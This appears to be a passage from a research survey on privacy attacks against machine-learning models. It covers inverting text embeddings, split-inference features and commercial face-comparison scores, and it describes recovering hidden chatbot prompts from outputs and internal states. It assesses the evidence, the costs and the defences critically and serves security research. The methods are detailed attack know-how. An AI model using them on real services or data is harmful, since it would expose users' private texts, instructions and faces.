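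Full access helped much more when data were scarce. It raised the count from 39 to 52 with 500 hospital records and from 25 to 82 with 500 census records. The census gap probably overstates the model's contribution, because the imputer did poorly with 500 records, worse even than with 50. The census records also list each person's native country, so an attacker could have picked out people born in China or Vietnam without training anything.

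Jayaraman and Evans write that the full-access attack can "reliably identify some records" that imputation would miss. To find such records, they gave the attacker 5,000 records and looked for people whom the imputer rated unlikely to have the sensitive value but the full-access attack rated highly. In the hospital data, about 76 of the 10,000 people met this test and about 39 of them were actually Hispanic, so the attacker would be wrong about half the time. In the census data, about four people met it and three of them were actually Asian, so "reliably" applies to only a handful of people.

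Even these discoveries mostly did not depend on the patients' records being in the training set. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 exposed patients from the training set and retrained the model, about 23 remained exposed. They also trained models with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the added noise did not remove the general pattern. The full-access attack on the hospital model still found 49 Hispanic patients per 100 named from the training set and 48 per 100 named from outside it.

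### When the model supplies the statistics

The computer scientist Frank McSherry argued in 2016 that inferring something about a person from a general pattern is science and not a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans reply that this holds only if the attacker already knows the pattern. A hospital group's private records may contain unpublished patterns, and an attacker who holds only 50 records can learn them from a model trained on the group's data.

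The person identified suffers the same harm whether or not their record was in the training data. They also can't prevent it by withholding their record, as with the 23 patients who remained exposed after retraining. *Robust Privacy* treats the warfarin attack as a leak about whoever's details go into the model when it makes a prediction, such as a patient who receives a dose recommendation years after training ended.

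The reply is weaker for warfarin. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had proposed ways to predict the dose from these genes and other patient details, so an attacker could have found the correlation in published work. The reply is stronger for an unpublished pattern, but someone has to show that the attacker couldn't have learned the pattern elsewhere.

### Studies since 2022

Most later work accepts the 2022 result. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, calls it the "imputation issue" and notes that recent studies compare inference with and without the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that a result should measure only what the attacker gains beyond population frequencies and ordinary imputation. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to synthetic tables, which owners release in place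 of real records. A standard imputation tool trained on such a table is essentially an attack, so any better imputation tool is also a better attack.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz raise the main challenge in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*. They argue that a real attacker can't get data that closely match the private records, so a fair baseline is an imputer with mismatched data. On the same census records that Mehnaz and colleagues used, an imputer was right for 74.5% of people with matching data and 65.1% with mismatched data. The attack with scores was right for 70.0%, and the attack with labels for 70.6%.

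That standard is easy to meet, because the one-line income rule is right about 70% of the time on these records and needs no data. In a separate test, the imputer fell behind when only 10% or 20% of its records had the positive value, compared with 52% of the training data. An attacker could correct much of that mismatch with published marriage rates.

Their more promising idea is to attack only the most exposed people. For each group, such as an occupation, the attacker changes the missing field in every record and measures how much the model's confidence changes. The field tends to correlate most with the outcome in the groups where confidence changes most. Attacking the most exposed tenth of the census records raised accuracy to about 82%, the same as a well-matched imputer that also chose its own tenth of the records. When Kabir and colleagues defined groups by several fields at once,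 the attacks reached 87% and the imputer 78%.

This nine-point lead is the best evidence since 2022 that querying the model can improve on well-informed guessing. But the lead is hard to interpret because each method chose its own tenth of the people. If nearly everyone in the chosen tenth had the same marital status, always guessing that status would score just as well.

The same problem affects their most striking result, 100% accuracy for only the most exposed 1% of patients in the hospital data. For the most exposed 5%, the attacks were right 66% to 68% of the time, while the well-matched imputer was right 73% of the time. The missing field was the patient's sex, and the attacker chose groups partly by admission diagnosis, so the 1% may consist largely of patients whose diagnosis already reveals their sex.

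## Recovering inputs from embeddings, features and language-model outputs

The attacks in this section try to recover an input using only what a model computed from it, such as an embedding. They expose what a user typed or an organisation stored, even if it was never in any training set. In attribute inference, by contrast, the attacker already has most of the record.

Embeddings are the most common target. A search system built on them turns every document into a vector and finds the vectors closest to the query's. Each vector has plenty of room for a short text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers, which take up 49,152 bits at 32 bits each, while a text of 80 characters takes up 640 bits. Organisations still often keep these vectors in a database that an outside company runs, because they assume a list of numbers reveals little.

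In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) asked whether embeddings also reveal data used to train the encoders, the models that compute them. They took sentences from the encoders' training data, blanked out names and places, and embedded the result. A second model then used that embedding to estimate the probability of the original sentence and of a version with false names. They concluded that training data leak. However, the tester has to supply both versions, so the test is closer to membership inference than to reconstruction.

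### Guess, embed, compare, correct

The best-known attack on text embeddings is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker has a stolen vector $e$, knows which encoder $\phi$ produced it, and can send texts to that encoder. The attack has four steps:

1. A network called the inverter turns $e$ into a first guess at the text, $x_0$.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and receives its vector, $\phi(x_0)$.
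3. A second network, the corrector, compares this vector with the stolen one and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors stop getting closer.

The corrector $C$ sees both vectors, the difference between them and the current wording:

$$x_{t+1} = C\big(e,\; \phi(x_t),\; e - \phi(x_t),\; x_t\big)$$

With each repeated query, the attacker learns how far off the latest guess is, which a single pass through an inversion network can't show. In its strongest 2023 setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of one).

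In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes ran vec2text on two current commercial encoders and an older open one, GTR-base. They trained a separate inverter and corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million short web passages. Training for the commercial encoder from OpenAI took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, allowing up to five corrections. The table shows the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

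| Texts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% figure comes from requests to a chatbot that contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not from patient notes. Many of these requests probably share stock phrasing, which helps a network that has learned how such requests are usually worded. When a language model reworded the general instructions, exact recovery fell for all three encoders.

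Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with the wrong vector, which would have shown how much the networks can predict from common phrasing alone. The missing test matters less for exact matches than for their looser measures of similarity, because a network without the right vector would seldom produce the same 60 characters by chance but could easily produce something vaguely similar.

With 800 texts, the sampling error on the 47.4% is about 3.5 percentage points either way. This excludes variation between training runs, because each attack was trained only once. Only one kind of attack was tested, so the encoders might rank differently under another. More corrections or a wider search could raise every figure.

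Longer texts are probably much harder to recover. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text on GTR-base and scored the results with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short runs of words two texts share. The attack scored between 0.54 and 0.81 on four collections whose texts averaged 22 to 30 tokens, but only 0.10 on news items averaging about 61 tokens. They cut the output off at 32 tokens, which accounts for some of the drop, but a fixed-size vector also has to hold more information when the text is longer.

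### Fewer pairs of texts and vectors

Vec2text is trained on millions of texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker who can query the encoder freely can generate these pairs, but one with a small query budget or only a leaked sample cannot.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, avoid most of this training by doing it on an encoder of their own. The attacker trains a text generator to turn the local encoder's vectors back into text, using 150,000 public samples. The attacker then needs only a translation from the target's vectors to the local ones. For each leaked text $i$, let $v_i$ be the target's vector and $a_i$ the local encoder's vector, both written as rows. The translation is the matrix $W$ that minimises

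$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - v_i W \rVert^2.$$

The translation from the target encoder's vectors to the local encoder's has an exact solution, computed in one step. Chen and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 training pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders, while Vec2text stayed below 20 on the encoders they tried. ALGEN's text generator scored only 54 on the local encoder's own vectors, so more of the shortfall from 100 came from the generator than from the translation.

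They also report that a single pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a score of about 10. Random vectors scored 7. With one pair, the solution turns any stolen vector $u$ into

$$uW = \frac{u \cdot v_1}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2}\, a_1,$$

which is always a multiple of the same local vector, $a_1$. Almost everything that distinguishes one stolen text from another is gone before the generator starts. The result with 30 pairs, a score above 20, is much better evidence that a small leak helps.

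The attacker in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also has leaked pairs, about 8,000 in the experiments, but can't query the encoder and trains a surrogate of it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) summarises the results for an OpenAI encoder. Compared with training on the leaked pairs alone, using the surrogate raised ROUGE-L from 14 to 22 on Wikipedia sentences and from 6 to 13 on news. These scores suggest that the recovered text shares some wording with the original but isn't close to it.

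*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires no leaked pairs of text and embeddings and no training in advance, but it still depends on queries to the target encoder. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker sends some of them to the target. The attacker uses each of these sentences and its returned embedding to update a linear translation between a local encoder and the target. The translation then helps to choose among the next proposals.

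### No pairs and no access to the encoder

An attacker who steals a database may find only vectors, with no texts and no sign of which encoder made them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this attacker, who knows only that the hidden documents are text in a certain language. The attacker can freely use a different encoder and tries to translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's embedding space.

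The vec2vec method relies on the idea that encoders arrange meanings in similar ways. If questions about dogs lie close to questions about cats in one space, they probably do in another. Vec2vec trains two translators, $F_1$ from the unknown encoder's space to the known encoder's and $F_2$ back again, and imposes three main conditions. The translated vectors must look, as a group, like real vectors from the other encoder. Translating a vector there and back must return it almost unchanged, so that $F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x$. Vectors that were close together before translation must stay close together afterwards.

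Jha and colleagues trained models to translate vectors between five text encoders. They used a million vectors from each encoder, computed from questions and Wikipedia passages, with no text in common between encoders. Depending on the encoders, 82% to 100% of the new vectors they translated were closer to the target encoder's vector for the same text than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

The attacker needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

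Jha and colleagues tried to extract three kinds of information from the translated vectors, and the results got worse as the information became more specific. They identified a tweet's topic, out of 19 topics, 24% to 38% of the time. The correct vectors did no better, at 24% to 34%, so the translation lost nothing that this method could detect.

For hospital records, one test translated stolen vectors from one encoder to another, listed the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions, and counted a success if at least one was right. Between encoders built on different underlying models, translated vectors succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors. An attacker with the right encoder would have succeeded at least 76% of the time. Untranslated vectors gave better results than translated ones in all six pairings of encoders built on the same underlying model.

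The medical test was also easier than a real theft in one way, because the translators had trained on a million Wikipedia-style vectors from the hidden encoder. A thief who had only vectors of patient records would have to train on those.

Finally, they used an existing inversion method to turn translated vectors into text. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information about 80% of 50 company emails. For an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval, the attack returned a sentence about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the email's topic but not the amount or the sender. Some other outputs included part of a name.

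| Attack | Queries to the target encoder | Text–vector pairs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Yes, for each guess | Millions | The encoder's identity |
| Chen and colleagues | None once the attacker has the pairs | Up to 1,000 | A local encoder and text generator |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | None | About 8,000, leaked | Other texts, ideally of the same kind |
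| Kim and colleagues | Yes, during the attack | None in advance | A language model and a local encoder |
| Jha and colleagues | None | None | Tens of thousands of stolen vectors |

### Working out which encoder a service uses

Hiding the encoder's name may not stop an attacker from identifying it, so the last row of that table may not apply. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the encoder behind a search system that returned only documents, with no vectors, scores or ranking. The attacker needs a list of candidate encoders and a copy of the document collection, which is realistic to obtain if the system searches public material.

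The attacker builds the same search system with each candidate and sends the same questions to all of them. For each question, the attacker compares the set of documents from the real service, $S$, with the candidate's set, $S'$:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

If each set has three documents and they share two, $J$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out.

The researchers tested 13 open encoders, treating each in turn as the unknown one. A language model wrote one question per document. Of the 7,433 questions, 1,249 ruled out every wrong candidate at once when the service returned three documents, and 4,547 did when it returned five. Strings of random letters worked in all 11 trials, presumably because there is no reason for different encoders to give similar results on meaningless text.

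A service can refuse to return documents that are not similar enough to the query. A similarity threshold of 0.5 stopped the random strings from working, and a threshold of 0.75 left only eight of the ordinary questions effective. But an attacker needs only one effective question. The 0.75 threshold also cut the share of relevant documents found from 97% to 39% for one popular small encoder.

The method assumes that the right encoder is on the list and that the attacker's copy behaves exactly like the real service. If the service splits or reorders documents in a way the attacker hasn't copied, the right encoder could also return a different set, and the rule would discard it. Even a correct identification gives the attacker only the encoder's name, and they still have to steal the vectors.

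### Adding noise to the vectors

An organisation can add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing or sending it. Earlier work settled on Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$, which badly disrupts vec2text but hardly affects search. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who expects the noise.

They first explain why vec2text does so badly. The noise in a vector of 768 entries has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$. If the service also adds noise to the attacker's queries, the corrector compares two noisy vectors, and the noise in their difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector increasingly responds to the noise.

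Their attack, DAEI, first passes every vector through a denoiser $h$. Normally, training a denoiser requires clean vectors for comparison, which this attacker doesn't have. A statistical identity known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate gets around this. For a noisy vector $y$ with $d$ entries, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{div}\, h(y) - d\sigma^2.$$

The first term grows as the output moves away from the observed vector. The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\, h(y)$, measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input, so it penalises a denoiser that copies the noise. On average, the whole expression equals the squared distance from the output to the clean vector, yet it can be computed without the clean vector. For example, a denoiser that returns its input unchanged scores $0 + 2d\sigma^2 - d\sigma^2 = d\sigma^2$, the expected squared norm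 of the noise it left in.

The attacker can estimate $\sigma$ to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times. Wang and colleagues trained the attack on up to seven million texts and tested it on short ones.

| Attack on GTR-base | BLEU | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Vec2text trained without noise, used on noisy vectors | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 |
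| DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| ZSinvert | 0.01 | 0.15 |

DAEI's BLEU score was 78% of what vec2text achieved without noise. On a second encoder, it scored 0.32, compared with 0.44 without noise. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered DAEI's score on GTR-base only to 0.40. The usual level of noise therefore protects much better against attackers who ignore it than against those who plan for it.

A real attacker might do better still by averaging repeated queries. If the service draws fresh noise for each query, averaging 100 vectors returned for the same text cuts the noise to a tenth, which would give the attacker nearly clean vectors for their own training texts. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but don't use it. Averaging doesn't help with a stolen vector that the attacker has seen only once.

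ZSinvert, in the last row, uses a language model to search for a text whose vector matches the stolen one, without training for the particular encoder. Its guesses had vectors close to the stolen ones (cosine similarity 0.86, maximum 1) but shared few words with the original texts. A close vector match is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the right text.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) proposes a defence in which an encoder returns a separate noisy vector for every four tokens. A zero-shot search of up to ten rounds recovered no meaningful wording from these vectors or from their average. This is limited evidence that the defence works, because in Wang and colleagues' tests the same kind of search also failed on vectors from which DAEI recovered most of the words. An attack trained on the new encoder's output would be a harder test, especially as one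 vector per four tokens can hold more detail than one vector for the whole text.

### Features sent from a device to a server

Some phones and cameras run the first layers of a vision network and send the intermediate values, called features, to a server that runs the rest. This arrangement, called split inference, keeps the photograph on the device, but the features may still reveal what was in it.

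In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee compared three attackers who see these features. An attacker with full access to the device's layers searches for an image that produces the same features. An attacker who can only query the layers sends in images, records their features and trains an inversion network on the pairs. An attacker who can do neither trains a substitute for the layers and inverts that. Even this third attacker could recover inputs.

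*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) presents a query-only attack that requires no knowledge of the network's architecture or of the layer that produced the features. Its inversion model learns from 68,410 images and their features, all collected in advance, and makes no further queries to the network.

An inversion model trained only on squared error would return a blurry average of the possible images, as Yang and colleagues' network did. Perera and colleagues instead predict both the average and how much the possible images vary around it. They draw a random starting point from that range and turn it into a sharp picture with a modified version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which receives the features throughout the process. Each run on the same features gives a slightly different picture, because the generator fills in details that the features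 don't determine.

The reconstructions are close enough to the originals to be useful. On five modern networks, a separate image classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 79% to 81% of the time. The best earlier method, retrained under the same conditions, scored only one or two percentage points lower. These figures don't show whether a face or number plate in the picture is correct, and a generator might invent such details.

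In Perera and colleagues' tests on one network, heavy JPEG compression of the features hindered reconstruction more than DISCO, a defence that removes part of the features, and reduced accuracy less. An object-finding model scored 65.9% on reconstructions from the unaltered features, 60.2% with DISCO and 37.7% with compression. DISCO lowered the network's accuracy by 2.0 points, and compression lowered it by 0.8 points. They retrained the attack on the altered features in both cases, so the results account for an attacker who knows about the change.

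The attack still depends on favourable conditions. The attacker must be able to run tens of thousands of images through the device's layers, and each position in the features must describe the corresponding part of the image. The training and test images also both came from ImageNet, so there was no distribution shift.

### Prompts behind a language model's output

Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, which the model processes before the user's message. The model's output depends on all of this text, so it may reveal the instructions.

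A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 2. Some services return these probabilities, while others return only the text. In either case, an attacker can collect prompts and their outputs, then train a second model to recover the prompt from the output.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compared existing attacks of both kinds on the same 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. It also tested attacks on the model's internal states, the values passed from one layer to the next, in which the attacker had full access to the model's weights. The layer numbers in the table are out of 32.

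| What the attacker sees | Prompts recovered exactly | Token overlap (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 16.2% | 75.9 |
| Next-token probabilities | 25.4% | 75.2 |
| Internal states, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Internal states, layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Internal states, layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Internal states, layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Internal states, layer 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough estimate of the effect of withholding probabilities. The attacker recovers about a third fewer prompts word for word, but the token overlap stays the same. Withholding probabilities may therefore protect an exact phrase or a password better than it protects the general content of the instructions. The two attacks also differ in design, which may explain part of the gap. And people can often guess a question from its answer, so some of the 75.9 needs no special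 attack.

Internal states become visible when several companies each run some of a large model's layers, or when an outside auditor monitors them for signs of false or unsafe answers. These states include a vector for every token, while a text embedding compresses the whole text into a single vector, so internal states leave long prompts far more exposed. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with a token overlap of 86.9, although they recovered none of their long prompts perfectly.

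That result required the weights. An attacker who can only observe the internal states may be able to get suitable weights elsewhere, because many private models are modified versions of public ones. Dong and colleagues check for this with autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. The attacker trains one autoencoder on the states of each public model, then sends texts to the target and sees which autoencoder best rebuilds the target's states. If the best one is accurate enough, the target probably derives from the public model that autoencoder was trained on. Fine-tuning usually changes the states only slightly, so the attacker can use the public model as a surrogate in the full-access attack.

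If no public model fits, the attacker trains a translation model on texts and the internal states they produce. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this attack reached a token overlap of 81.6, close to that of the full-access attack. The attacker needs texts similar to the victim's and must be able to see the target's internal states for texts they choose. An ordinary chatbot customer can't see those states, but a company running some of the model's layers could.

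## Evidence from commercial services, incident records and practitioners

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far on models they had trained or downloaded themselves. The main exceptions are commercial text encoders and face-comparison services. A face-comparison service takes two photographs and returns a score for how likely they are to show the same person. A bank, for example, can keep a photograph of each customer, called the enrolled face, and compare it with a new photograph at every login.

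Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, attacked three commercial services, Amazon's CompareFaces, Face++ and Kairos, along with five open face-recognition models. Their attacker tries to make a face that the system will accept as the enrolled person, without ever seeing the enrolled photograph. With 100 queries per person, the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time on Amazon's service and more than 96% of the time on an open model called CosFace. Earlier attacks of this kind had used more than 50,000 queries.

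The enrolled photograph is an input to the service and does not have to be in the model's training set. These results show what an attacker can learn about a service's users from its scores. They do not show whether anyone could recover the photographs used to train Amazon's model.

### How a hundred scores locate a face

A face-recognition model turns each photograph into an embedding, here called a template, which typically has 512 entries and a length of 1. The similarity of two photographs is the dot product of their templates. It is 1 for identical templates and 0 for perpendicular ones.

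The attacker can't see the service's templates but can download another face-recognition model. The attack relies on well-trained models arranging faces in much the same way, so that two faces have about the same similarity in either model. The attacker prepares a fixed set of probe faces and computes their templates with the downloaded model. If $A$ holds one probe template per row, $y$ is the unknown template of the enrolled face, and $s$ lists the similarities that the service reveals, then

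$$s \approx A y, \qquad \hat{y} = A^{+} s.$$

Here $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, which gives the shortest vector that best fits the equations. If the probes are perpendicular, the answer is the sum of the probe templates, each multiplied by its score. Nearly parallel probes would repeat the same measurement and magnify small errors. A second network then turns $\hat{y}$ into a picture. *From Measurement to Mitigation* reran the attack on other image encoders with 99 probes and no further guesses.

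About 100 equations can't determine 512 unknowns. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, work out how close the attacker can get. If templates pointed evenly in all directions, $k$ probes in $d$ dimensions would give an average similarity of about

$$\sqrt{k/d} = \sqrt{100/512} \approx 0.44.$$

That is enough to pass a threshold of 0.34, which would take about 60 probes. Passing a threshold of 0.54 would take about 151. On one open model, a threshold of 0.54 is strict enough to let through about one false match in a million. On this reasoning, a service could stop the attack by raising its threshold.

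### Amazon's strictest setting

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) improved the attack by choosing probes along the 100 directions in which the templates of real faces vary most. They also had the service compare the probes with each other, which shows where its arrangement of faces differs from the attacker's. If $S$ is the matrix of those comparisons, the estimate becomes $\hat{y} = A^{\top} S^{-1} s$. Finally, they trained a better network for turning templates into pictures.

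Amazon's scores run from 0 to 100, with a default match threshold of 80. Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement. The table shows how often the service accepted the reconstruction as the enrolled person in tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs.

| Attack, with 100 queries per enrolled face | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
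| 2024 attack, as first reported | 27.0% | 13.9% | – |
| 2024 attack, repeated in 2026 | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With better probes | 99.6% | 97.4% | 46.7% |
| With better probes and the correction | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With the new picture network as well | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

On two other collections, the full attack passed the strictest threshold 95.2% and 96.9% of the time. The repeat of the 2024 attack did slightly worse than the original, perhaps because Amazon had updated its model in between. Most of the later improvement came from choosing better probes, which required no extra queries.

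The 2025 attack falls between the other two. It had to produce a face with a chosen attribute, such as a particular sex, that the service would still match to the target. In the main tests on Amazon's service, it succeeded up to 93.9% of the time at the default threshold and 13.7% at a threshold of 99. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on speaker recognition by the same research group.

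Tests on open models show how much the attacker loses by not having the weights. With the 2024 method, reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.33 to the target. This rose to 0.46 when the attacker had the target's own model, to 0.53 with a perfect picture network as well, and to 0.64 with the best probes. The full 2026 attack, without the target's weights, passed the one-in-a-million threshold 33% to 89% of the time on three open models. It did worst on the model whose architecture and training differed most from the attacker's.

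### A match without a likeness

All of these Amazon tests use the service under attack to measure whether the attack succeeded. Kim and colleagues report that the 2026 reconstructions look unlike the people they match, even when the score is above 99. Such matches are a serious problem for a company that uses the service to check identities, but they are much weaker evidence that the attacker learns what someone looks like. The 2024 study, however, reports that some identifying features carried over to other recognition systems.

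The researchers also tested the 2025 attack on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, using their own faces. They turned selfies into profile pictures of people who looked quite different, in some cases of another sex, and used these to register. They then passed the apps' live face checks as themselves and received verification badges. Pictures made with Amazon's scores can therefore fool other companies' products, although the test put nobody's private photographs at risk.

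An Amazon account alone is not enough to reconstruct a stranger's photograph, because the comparison service scores pairs of photographs that the customer supplies. An attacker who could supply the victim's photograph would not need to reconstruct it. The attacker would need access to a system that already holds the photograph, accepts about 100 probe faces for comparison with it, and reveals the exact scores. An employee or developer who can see the service's raw responses might have this access. The number of systems that give outsiders such access is unknown, and the 2026 study did not attack any live deployment.

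The scores also have to be precise. Kim and colleagues estimate the similarity $c$ behind Amazon's score with a curve that works out to roughly

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{99}{1 + e^{25(0.25 - c)}}.$$

A probe with a similarity of −0.1, 0 or 0.1 to the target would score about 0.02, 0.2 or 2.3 out of 100. Most of the information is therefore in the decimals of scores that any user would read as "no match". Rounding scores to whole numbers would remove much of it, and withholding every score below 80 would remove nearly all of it, with little effect on honest users.

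Kim and colleagues also suggest hiding the scores, but warn that insiders could still see them. Another defence is to train the recognition model to arrange faces differently from public models. One such model cut the attack's success to 0.13% at the one-in-a-million threshold. However, the attacker in that test used the same downloaded model throughout, and might have done better with one trained in the same way as the defended model.

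### What queries cost, and what the price leaves out

Amazon charged \$0.001 per comparison in 2026, the same basic rate that *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021) found at Amazon and Microsoft. Kim and colleagues put the cost of their attack at \$0.20 for the first person and \$0.10 for each one after that. The extra \$0.10 for the first person pays for comparing the probes with one another, which the attacker does only once.

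The next table applies the same price to attacks on classifiers and shows how long the queries would take under the rate limits of two commercial services. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists these limits as about 3 queries a second on basic paid plans at Face++ and 20 a minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face.

| Attack | Queries for one person | Cost | Time at 3 a second | Time at 20 a minute |
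|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 attack on enrolled faces | 200 | \$0.20 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| SMILE (scores) | 3,500 | \$3.50 | 19 minutes | 3 hours |
| BREP-MI (labels) | About 60,000 | \$60 | 6 hours | 2 days |
| RLB-MI (scores) | 80,000 | \$80 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| LOKT (labels) | 12.66 million | \$12,660 | 7 weeks | 14 months |

Neither price nor speed would stop a motivated attacker from running the attacks in the first four rows. Limits of this size matter mainly for LOKT, but a paid Azure account, which allows 10 queries a second by default, would cut the wait to about 15 days. With volume discounts, LOKT's queries would have cost about \$9,800 at Amazon's 2021 rates if the attacker made them all in one month.

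The price leaves out failed attacks. SMILE failed more than half the time on one of its targets, and an attacker without a photograph of the victim can't easily tell which reconstructed faces are wrong. The price also leaves out the effort of opening accounts, although MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that real attackers have opened them.

Detection may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of queries. Many attacks choose each query based on the previous answer. BREP-MI, for example, keeps sending variations of one face. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that providers can detect such sequences and refuse further requests. The attack on enrolled faces avoids this pattern because the attacker chooses all the probes in advance. But nearly every probe fails to match, so a login system that locks an account after five failures would stop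 the attack almost at once. At the 99 threshold, success stayed low until the attacker had used about 50 probes.

The largest omission from the \$3.50 and \$80 figures is that SMILE and RLB-MI need a score for a named person, and a face-comparison service has no list of names. Celebrity-recognition services come closer because they return a name and a confidence score, but celebrities' faces are already public. The figures are best read as the price of attacking a private classifier, such as a company's staff-recognition system, if its owner sold access at the same rate.

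### Incident records

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, rates the techniques in its catalogue by the evidence behind them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

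In the July 2026 version of its catalogue, MITRE rates model inversion as Feasible, the lowest level. It gives membership inference the same rating, but rates copying a model by querying it as Realized. The broader category containing all three is also rated Realized, which could mislead a reader who looks only at the heading. PromptRiskDB's *Invert AI Model*, a page built on the same catalogue, lists no case studies for model inversion.

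The catalogue defines model inversion narrowly, as using confidence scores to reconstruct training data, so an incident in which a thief turned stolen text embeddings back into documents might not appear under that entry. The tests on Amazon's service arguably count as a demonstration on a realistic system, but they recovered enrolled faces rather than training data.

In *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers*, the trade publication Biometric Update called attacks on face templates "mostly theoretical, at least so far", but warned that the 2024 study might change that.

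An empty record says little if incidents would rarely reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 model inversion attacks took place and each had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none did is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so an empty record would be the most likely result. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, an empty record would be almost impossible, at about one in a million.

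The chance that a real attack would be noticed and recorded in the catalogue is probably low. The attacker's queries can look like ordinary use, much of the work can happen on the attacker's own computer, and the owner's data stay in place. A victim whose face turns up somewhere has no way to know that it came from a model. The catalogue is also small, with 33 case studies of all kinds in its September 2025 version.

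The Realized rating for model copying points slightly the other way, because copying also works through ordinary queries, yet evidence of its real use has come to light. Motive may explain the difference between copying and inversion. A copied model has obvious commercial value, whereas someone who wants a face or a medical record can often find a photograph online or break into a database.

### What practitioners report

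Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The anonymous 43-question survey asked, among other things, who could access a project's training data, model, and model inputs and outputs. It distinguished access within the company, which included clients, from access by outsiders. Participants with several projects answered about one of them.

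Grosse and colleagues' main finding is that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. Companies generally let people both query a model and see its outputs, or do neither. Attacks that mislead or copy a model through queries assume more queries than are allowed in practice, and the assumptions behind privacy attacks don't match how companies use AI. However, the researchers found that every type of attack they examined was possible in some of the projects, and they note that some attacks need few queries.

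The survey casts more doubt on attacks that need 80,000 queries than on those that need 100 or 3,500. It is also only indirect evidence on model inversion, which it did not examine. Of the six attacks it did examine, the closest were membership inference and an attack that infers general properties of the training data. The questions also did not distinguish confidence scores from labels alone, a difference that can matter a good deal to an attacker.

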